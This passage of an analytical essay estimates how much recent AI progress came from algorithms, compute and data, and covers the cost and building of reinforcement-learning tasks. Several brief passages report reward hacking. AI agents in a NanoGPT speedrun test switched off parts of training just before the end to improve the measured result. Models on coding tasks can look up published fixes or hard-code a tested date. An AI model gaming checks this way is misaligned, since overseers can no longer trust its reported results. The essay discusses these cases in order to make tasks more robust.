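The same disagreement arises over scaling. Training a known design on more text is not a new algorithm, but some people argue that realising one should do it was algorithmic progress. In the Chinchilla case, developers got better models from the same compute once they knew to use more data. Since compute did not increase, the argument goes, the gain must have come from that knowledge. Others reply that this gives too much credit to an obvious idea. In their view, developers try such ideas once they have enough compute, which was the scarce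 input.

Both sides are partly right, but their disagreement is mostly about history. In 2019 it was very unclear whether larger language models would keep improving, and the organisations that bet they would gained a lead. Under the definition used here, those organisations made a discovery but did not invent a new algorithm. Magma can now use that result for free because others have published it. It would still have to test which of today's known methods keep working at a scale nobody has tried. Those tests would be expensive, but a rich company can pay for them.

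### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to compare a better optimiser with a cleaner dataset, and the usual one is training compute. Davidson and colleagues describe how to calculate a compute-equivalent gain:

1. Train a model with compute *C*, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the same compute and the improvement, and measure its performance.
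3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that the old method would need to match the improved model.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One can also hold performance fixed. Suppose a certain level on a task used to take 10²⁵ FLOP and now takes 2 × 10²⁴. The gain is

10²⁵ / (2 × 10²⁴) = 5.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who spends 10²⁵ FLOP today has

5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

of effective compute. The new model should perform about as well as one that used the old method and five times as much physical compute. This assumes that the gain is the same at both budgets, which is false for improvements that grow with scale, such as the Transformer.

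The measure is convenient but can mislead in several ways. The most serious problem is that the old method's performance may level off below the target, however much compute it uses. *C*′ then does not exist, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined. This is the case that matters for Magma. Nobody has built the scientist model, so nobody can calculate how much compute it would take with today's methods, or whether any amount would be enough.

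The size of a gain also depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's extra training improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but they found no gain on many other language benchmarks. The same problem arises with reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. (This is the Kaplan from the Chinchilla case, now chief science officer at Anthropic.) In his comparison of three OpenAI models, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. The move to reasoning models therefore barely changed the loss, but it raised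 the index score more than GPT-4.5's extra pretraining did.

Distillation inflates the measure in a different way. Training DistilBERT took 3 percent of the compute used to train its teacher, which counts as a gain of about 33-fold, but only a company that already has a teacher gets that gain. A company that must train the teacher first uses 103 percent of the teacher's compute in total, so it saves no training compute, though the small model takes less compute to run.

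Analysts can also easily count the same improvement under both hardware and software. Byrnes imagines a company whose training runs achieve 60 percent of their chips' top speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Engineers then get it back to 60. This makes the system 1.5 times as fast, which could be called algorithmic progress. But if the company had doubled its number of chips, its usable compute has only doubled, and multiplying 2 by 1.5 would wrongly give a tripling. A commenter gathered published figures for large runs that suggest this is common. Google's PaLM reached 46 percent of top speed in 2022, and Meta's Llama 4 reached 39 percent in 2025. Much of the engineering seems to have gone into keeping growing clusters from slowing down.

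Outsiders also often don't know how much compute a company used. According to Faisal, Kaplan's article revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far below outside estimates. Anyone who relied on those estimates attributed too much of the models' gains to compute.

Even published losses do not show what caused an improvement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI. gw (2026), in the pseudonymous post *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI fixed problems that had held up its pretraining for two years, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and then used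 compute it had been unable to use well. In that case, the faster fall would combine the effects of new methods, engineering and scale.

### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes applied his categories to an unusually clear example. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. By early 2026, nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggested that the fall might break down like this:

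| Source of the saving | Byrnes's estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6 | About 30 percent more computation per dollar each year for seven years |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | Changes to the network, the optimiser and similar parts |
| Optimisations | 2.5 | Faster code and better use of the chips |
| Data | 8 | Curated educational pages in place of pages linked from Reddit |

Byrnes picked the four numbers partly so that they would multiply to 600. Only the hardware figure comes from a separate estimate, by Epoch AI. The other three are informed guesses that Byrnes says he did not check in detail.

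Two other results allow a rough check of Byrnes's estimates. Patel and Han's factors of 3.7 for models and 12.0 for data are not far from Byrnes's 5 and 8, and their largest runs used roughly a third as much compute as nanochat probably did. But according to The Decoder, training in the NanoGPT speedrun has become 33 times faster since May 2024 on the same standard of hardware, while Byrnes's factors for learning algorithms and optimisations together come to only 12.5 over seven years. The contest rewards tricks that suit one tiny model, so its results probably overstate what developers can use elsewhere, but Byrnes may well have set those two factors too low.

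Multiplying separate gains can also overstate their combined effect. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44, but when they changed the model recipe and the data together, the gain was only about 15. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that a group of improvements that should have multiplied to 21.7 gave 7.9 in combination. When improvements overlap, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which researchers add them, so there may be no single correct way to divide the 600.

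If Byrnes's split is about right, learning algorithms account for a quarter of the fall in price on a logarithmic scale, where each halving counts the same. Some of that quarter must come from better settings, so the share for new algorithms in the strict sense is smaller. But the split covers only the price of an ability that OpenAI already had in 2019, so Magma can't use it to learn whether the methods of 2019, at any price, would have produced the abilities that GPT-2 lacked.

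## How much past progress came from algorithms

GPT-2 is only one case, and Byrnes guessed at most of the breakdown. Other researchers have used data on hundreds of models to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Most of their estimates include gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

### Two ways to read the record

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, for which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result is a model's loss on one of three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The team started from a common scaling law,

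*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. The two fractions are the extra error that comes from having a finite model and finite data. The team then let both fractions shrink over time:

*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*ᵅ) e^(−*pt*) + (*B* / *D*ᵝ) e^(−*qt*)

Here *t* is time in years, and *p* and *q* measure how quickly methods improve. If *p* is positive, a model of a fixed size gets better every year, as though it had more parameters. Its effective size doubles every (α/*p*) ln 2 years, and its effective data doubles every (β/*q*) ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so the two growth rates add up. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every

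1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss has halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold saving each year.

The compute developers used grew even faster. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the result, it increased by a factor of about ten million, while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 62 percent of the growth in effective compute and methods for 38 percent.

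The fit assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is questionable. The companies with the most compute probably also have some of the best methods, so the fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, discusses this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Parker Whitfill had argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which Ho concedes is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

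The data also did not settle what form the improvement took. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation. In the one it chose, better methods act like a fixed multiplier on resources, but versions in which the slope of the scaling law changed fitted almost as well.

The other common approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and see how that minimum falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took this approach with models from 2023 to 2025 and got a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.)

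This approach assumes less about how compute, time and capability are related, but each line usually runs through only a handful of models, so one odd pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. The two models came from different companies, so the comparison is very weak evidence of what changed during the month.

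As the title of MIRI's study suggests, this approach mostly measures progress in catching up with existing models. The resources needed to catch up can fall very quickly even if the best methods for building a new model improve slowly.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

Both approaches need a measure of capability that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks become too easy before then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI collected the results of this study and several others:

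| Estimate | Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time term | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 (2 to 40) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Statistical model | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | Comparing models at similar capability | 10 (2 to 400) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute at a fixed level | 16 to 60 |
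| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess from all of the evidence | 10 (2 to 50) |

The interval in the top row is wider than the original study's because Epoch AI's version uses updated data. Epoch AI's own figure is an 80 percent interval and the only one in the table meant to cover post-training fully. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

Some narrower evidence also suggests that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Byrnes notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold, and that a study of falling prices for open models estimated about threefold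 after allowing for cheaper hardware.

The ranges are so wide mainly because outsiders have little data, especially on how much compute goes to post-training. Benchmarks can also distort the estimates, because measured efficiency rises faster than usefulness if developers train specifically for the tests. Ho thinks the estimates should be somewhat lower for this reason, but not much lower, because models generalise to some extent.

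A tenfold yearly gain also looks strange when we compare actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the gain between them should be around a millionfold. It is hard to see how DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and better attention could produce a gain that large. Better data probably explains some of the difference, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests. Ho's other explanation is that a few older discoveries became more valuable as developers used more compute.

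### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested this explanation by training models. They began with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time: the activation function (a simple non-linear step inside each layer), the encoding of word order, the normalisation that keeps numbers in a workable range, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser. Most of these changes cut compute by less than a factor of two, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

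All the changes together, including the replacement of the LSTM, gave only the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier. The team then included rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, data and tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens). This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still about 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

These tests all used very little compute, so the team next looked at how loss changes as models grow. It trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, subtracted an estimated floor from each loss, and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. The LSTM line was clearly shallower than the Transformer line. The team also built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of four components, and its line had almost the same slope as the modern Transformer's. So the tweaks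 to the Transformer since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing.

A difference in slope that looks small can matter enormously. Suppose that loss above the floor falls as *C*^−0.05 under an old method and as *C*^−0.07 under a new one, and that the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP. To match the new method at compute *C*, the old method needs *C*′, where

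(*C*′ / 10¹⁵)^0.05 = (*C* / 10¹⁵)^0.07.

Solving for *C*′ and dividing by *C* gives a compute-equivalent gain of

*C*′ / *C* = (*C* / 10¹⁵)^0.4.

| Compute used with the new method | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 16 |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 25,000 |

Developers make no new discovery between the top row and the bottom row. If they increase their compute 4.1-fold a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the gain rises by 76 percent a year. An analyst who always compared new models with the old method would record rapid algorithmic progress, even though all of it came from one discovery.

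Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their projections for a hypothetical series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

When the team extended its fitted lines to the compute of leading models, the missing progress mostly appeared. The move from LSTMs to Transformers was worth about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for 2023, the gains were:

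- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, when developers followed the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction to that rule
- 2.6-fold from everything else the team counted

These multiply to about 3,360, or roughly 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent. The 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 might come from better data, tokenisers, many small improvements that the team did not test, or errors in either total.

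The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the lines extend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A small error in either slope becomes a large one at the far end. An earlier version of the study put the total gain at over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The higher endpoint explains part of the difference, but the figures are clearly sensitive to the extrapolation.

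The LSTM line could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM line steeper, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. To check how much this could matter, the team varied the difference between the slopes by up to 25 percent. The exact multiples shifted, but the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

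The qualitative result is better supported than the numbers, because speech-recognition researchers had already found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, had also suggested that the gain from a change as large as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers might depend on scale. They estimated that gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

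### Dividing the credit

When gains depend on scale, the split between algorithms and compute depends on the order of the changes, as Byrnes's split did. In the example with the two slopes, suppose developers go from the old method at 10¹⁵ FLOP to the new method at 10²³. Their loss above the floor falls by a factor of about 3.6. If they switch methods before scaling up, the switch leaves the loss unchanged, and the whole reduction is attributed to compute. If they scale up first, the loss falls by a factor of 2.5, and the later switch contributes the remaining factor of 1.45. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share is either zero or 29 percent.

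One way to get a single number is to average over the possible orders, which gives 14 percent here. This average is called a Shapley value and comes from a method for dividing winnings fairly among the members of a team. According to Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to image recognition in 2022 and credited algorithms with 25 to 70 percent of the gains, compute with 30 to 55 percent and data with 10 to 30 percent. The average is a reasonable convention, but a company can't use it to work out what would have happened without the discovery.

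Magma would care more about what it would cost to do without the new method. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10²³ FLOP with the new method costs about $250,000, and matching it with the old method costs about $400 million, which a large company could pay. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method costs about $250 million, and matching it with the old one would cost about $6 trillion. Money can therefore replace a discovery of this kind while models are small, but it becomes a much worse replacement as they grow.

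The same arithmetic favours a company that already has the discovery. Magma is allowed to use the Transformer, so it can get the growing gains just by buying compute, unless the next few orders of magnitude of compute require another change as important as the Transformer.

### Gains without more compute

Some improvements do help at a fixed scale. Sanderson and colleagues measured gains of around 1.7-fold from components such as layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Over ten years that would compound to about 110-fold, a large gain, but far smaller than 22,000-fold.

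The NanoGPT speedrun looks like evidence for a faster rate. It has achieved a 33-fold speed-up since May 2024, or four- to fivefold a year, without any increase in scale. Each record improved on the previous one by about 4 percent on average, so many small improvements can add up even if none is comparable to the Transformer.

But some of these tricks probably suit only the contest's tiny model. The Decoder reports that when METR gave AI agents the same problem, some of them switched off parts of training just before the end, which improved the measured result but would have been useless in practice. Human contestants presumably avoid such blatant tricks.

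The speedrun also measures time, so faster code can count as progress even when training takes as many operations as before. But *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that savings in operations closely track savings in time, and that other software improvements add relatively little. If the same is true of the speedrun, most of its 33-fold gain came from better training rather than better use of the chips.

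Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale-dependence mostly doesn't undermine the high rates of algorithmic progress that people in the industry quote. Davidson, who also led the 2023 work on compute-equivalent gains, guesses that claims of tenfold yearly gains come from companies comparing their newest model with year-old methods, rather than with something as old as an LSTM.

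Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.

To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match its performance, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold. Compute grew only threefold between the two models, so that growth could inflate the result only slightly. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, compute grew by many orders of magnitude after the Transformer appeared.

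This is a good point about the measurement, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they calculate their gains this way. Davidson asks them to publish the figures. A yearly comparison also includes gains from better data, so even a true tenfold gain would not mean tenfold progress in algorithms.

### OpenAI's losses in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for a series of its models, a rare disclosure, but did not include the compute, data or methods behind each model. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The series covers 13 models, and the fit excludes an unreleased internal one.

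Ordinary scaling would not produce such a bend. Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each year, so loss falls by less each year. Something else must have changed, such as how fast OpenAI's compute grew, how well the company used it, or how the test relates to what the models learned.

The size of the change in effective compute is hard to work out because nobody knows the floor. GPT-5.2 had a loss of about 0.90, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76. If the gap to the floor shrinks as *C*^−0.05, the increase in effective compute needed for that fall is

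((0.90 − *E*) / (0.76 − *E*))²⁰.

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30-fold |
| 0.4 | about 700-fold |
| 0.6 | about 290,000-fold |

The loss floor can't be zero, so 30 is too low if the exponent is right. Beyond that, the published losses barely constrain the answer. OpenAI also says that as models approach the floor, progress in loss will look slower, but each small improvement will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence.

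OpenAI mainly credits progress to long-term research and compute, but gives no figure for either. It says AI also contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw's account of a two-year backlog fits this explanation and adds some dates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly where the two fitted lines meet. gw then estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to scale up again, perhaps in overlapping runs.

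gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. The arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and better pretraining methods add another threefold, as in the 2024 estimate. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years and about 3,400-fold in three. OpenAI's loss had barely moved since GPT-4 in early 2023, so a backlog of a few hundredfold would not require any unusual burst of discovery.

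If gw is right, the steep line mostly shows when OpenAI released the results of earlier work, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace. Loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, or a little under 0.06 a year. That is well above the early slope and well below the recent one. The average still doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute, because the benefits of both were delayed until OpenAI got its pretraining working.

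The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the bend may instead come partly from the test. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code, so they could have improved faster on this test than on text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but notes that the test dataset is small.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) offers some evidence against Ord's concern. For 19 open reasoning models, Ivanov measured the base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly and predicted capability about equally well, which makes it less likely that loss on code is generally misleading. The sample included none of OpenAI's leading models, so the result doesn't rule out an unusual shift towards code at OpenAI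 in 2026.

OpenAI's change of tokeniser with GPT-4o may also have distorted the earlier part of the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokeniser and 950 under the new one. A model that predicts the whole file equally well has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.91 per token becomes about 0.96. An uncorrected change would hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line too flat. It would not explain the fall in 2026 if the later models all use the same tokeniser.

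Anthropic's figures make a simple story about compute harder to believe. The company's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also falls over time but has flat stretches. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss. Companies can release several models built on the same pretrained network, or on very similar ones, and the loss then drops only when a new network arrives. A curve of loss against release date therefore tends to fall in steps, and a straight line through a few of those steps can look like a change of pace.

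Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is better evidence about algorithmic progress. Any of those models that matches Grok 4, from 2025, does so with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. That is a large gain for about a year, and roughly what Epoch AI's estimate would predict. But some of it could come from distillation, and much of the rest from better training tasks, which a company can pay people to make.

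## Making the tasks

Most problems people could write down are not much use for reinforcement learning as they stand. Besides tools and a grader, a training task needs a starting state, such as a folder of code or a mailbox of messages, and a goal clear enough that a competent person would know when they had finished.

The difficulty has to suit the model too. When training favours the attempts that beat their group's average, a model learns nothing from a task that it always solves or never solves. Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build environments for them. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success is

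1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73.

At the other end, a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. Tasks therefore wear out as the model improves, and the developer needs a steady flow of harder ones. (Some of these can come from the reject pile, because a task that the model never solves at the start of training may become learnable later.)

The interviewees cared most about preventing the model from getting the score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might instead search for the published solution or look at a later version of the code.

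### From a bug fix to a training task

Software projects are a good source of tasks because programmers keep a record of every change. Suppose the developers of a calendar program once fixed a bug that made recurring meetings vanish on 29 February. An engineer could turn that fix into a task as follows:

1. Restore the code to its state just before the fix, inside a sealed container with the right versions of all the other software it needs.
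2. Write a prompt based on the original bug report.
3. Run the project's tests on the code before and after the real fix. Tests that fail before and pass after will show whether the model has removed the bug. Tests that pass both times will show whether it has broken anything else.
4. Delete the project's later history and block access to the internet.
5. Have a current model attempt the task 64 or 128 times, and measure how often it succeeds.
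6. Read some of the successful attempts, look for cheating, and repair the task.

Software can do most of the restoring and running, so people spend their time mainly on the wording and the checks. If the prompt mentions only the vanishing meetings but a test also requires a particular error message, a correct fix will fail. If the test tries only one date, a model can pass by writing that date into the program. If the model fails every time, the engineer can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible until another person solves it without seeing the answer.

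People miss these problems even when they look for them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks of this kind that human programmers had screened. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the data industry, reports that OpenAI stopped using the set after an audit found real problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it covered. The audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is presumably lower. A developer who trained on the faulty tasks would sometimes have penalised correct work.

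For office tasks, someone first builds a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a booking site or a financial terminal, and other people then write tasks for it. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas each coding task usually needs its own environment. But the copy has to behave like the original. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI model hastily build a buggy website, which is useless for training.

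### The people and the prices

A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price of a deal by four or five. Chinese prices are similar. 硅星人 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of what a real user did in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a full recording of a complicated job.

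Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. That comes to between $2 million and $20 million, and OpenAI can reuse the copies for later models. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which began as a recruitment business. In February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers, finance staff and programmers, who earned up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year. About 91 percent came from companies that develop large models, and about two-thirds of the total went to contractors.

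Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. At $100 an hour, that would pay for roughly 4.1 million hours of work, or about 4,000 people working full time for six months. At $50 an hour, it would pay for twice as many people. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network contains more than five million experts. Most of them can't be doing more than a few hours of work a year, if any. But a network that large suggests that Magma, with unlimited money, could hire many times more people than the industry does now.

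Other suppliers are of a similar size. Epoch AI puts Surge AI's revenue at over $1 billion, and Lawfare cites reporting that the six leading Chinese developers together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. Besides hiring by the hour, Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026).

Money buys quantity more reliably than quality. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price per item had dropped to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest. Some suppliers also put experts' names on material the experts did not write. Buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. That is a good test, but it uses compute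 and catches the problem only after the developer has paid.

Many developers avoid some of this by making tasks themselves. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in bayesiansapien (2026), found that Chinese developers thought poorly of the data on sale and that their researchers spent a meaningful amount of time building environments. American companies have also brought more of the work in-house, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and to keep their plans secret. This is less efficient than it sounds because it takes researchers away from their research.

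Finding experts is apparently easier than managing them and checking their work, which one founder told Barber and Denain was the main limit on growth. Another interviewee worried about how to tell whether contractors had used a language model to do the job. A company can hire supervisors to deal with this, but good supervisors are also scarce.

### Compared with compute

AI companies spend far more on chips than on tasks. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or about $12 billion a year, went to training, research and internal use. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, about a twelfth as much. The true ratio is uncertain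 because the periods only partly overlap and Anthropic may have spent more or less than it planned.

Anthropic also spent less than about $5.3 billion on data in 2025. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and the rest also covered salaries, marketing and everything else. OpenAI is larger, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI reports.

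The comparison looks different for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million and that the model makes 64 attempts. One training run then costs

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A developer who saves $1,000 by buying a worse task could therefore waste more than that in compute. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and $15 per million tokens is probably well above what a large developer pays to run its own model. If an attempt really costs $1 instead of $7.50, the lifetime compute falls to $320, and paying $2,000 for a task is harder to justify.

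ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that expert data for post-training costs more than the marginal compute and expects it to become the bottleneck. This seems to contradict Anthropic's accounts, but the two comparisons use different measures of compute. ddkang counts the extra compute that post-training takes. Anthropic's bill also includes pretraining, experiments and failed runs. Human data could easily cost more than the post-training run that uses it and still be a small part of a company's budget.

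### Tasks with less human work

Developers can avoid much of the expense of paying experts to write tasks by using records of past software work. SWE-Universe had an AI agent carry out most of the steps in the calendar example on real code changes: setting up the project, writing a checking script, and confirming that the script rejected the old code and accepted the fix. This produced about 800,000 tasks. Buying that many would have cost $160 million, even at $200 each.

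Tasks can also be made from documents. Prime Intellect, which pays outsiders to contribute environments, has some based on textbook questions. Companies whose products people already use for work, such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, can build tasks from what their users do.

Models can also write new tasks, which a program then filters. The obvious filter is to have a current model attempt each task many times and keep those it solves sometimes but not always. This removes tasks that are too easy and most that are broken. It also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the model, because the filter can't distinguish them from impossible ones. Experts still have to solve those hard tasks, or at least check them, so automation is cheapest near the level that models have already reached.

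A small set of generated tasks can have a measurable effect. The K2 Team used only 5,600 tasks to achieve an 11-point gain in office work, though some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that environment.

Self-play removes human authors altogether. In 2025 a team led by Andrew Zhao at Tsinghua University built Absolute Zero, a system in which one language model both sets problems and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

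1 − *s*, or zero if *s* = 0.

The model is therefore rewarded most for problems it can only just solve, and not at all for impossible ones. The average score of a version with 7 billion parameters on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from about 40 to about 50 percent, without any human-written tasks in this stage of training.

The gain is impressive for such artificial exercises, but the method works only if a computer can work out the right answer to any problem the model invents. The same is true of Go, where the rules determine who has won. A model could just as easily invent a million questions about drug design, but no short program could find the answers.

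### Task length and the supply of data

According to one argument, data explains much of the most widely discussed trend in AI progress. METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability. This "time horizon" has grown roughly exponentially for years.

A longer task can be seen as a longer series of smaller challenges. If a model fails each one with probability *h*, its chance of getting through *n* of them is

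(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

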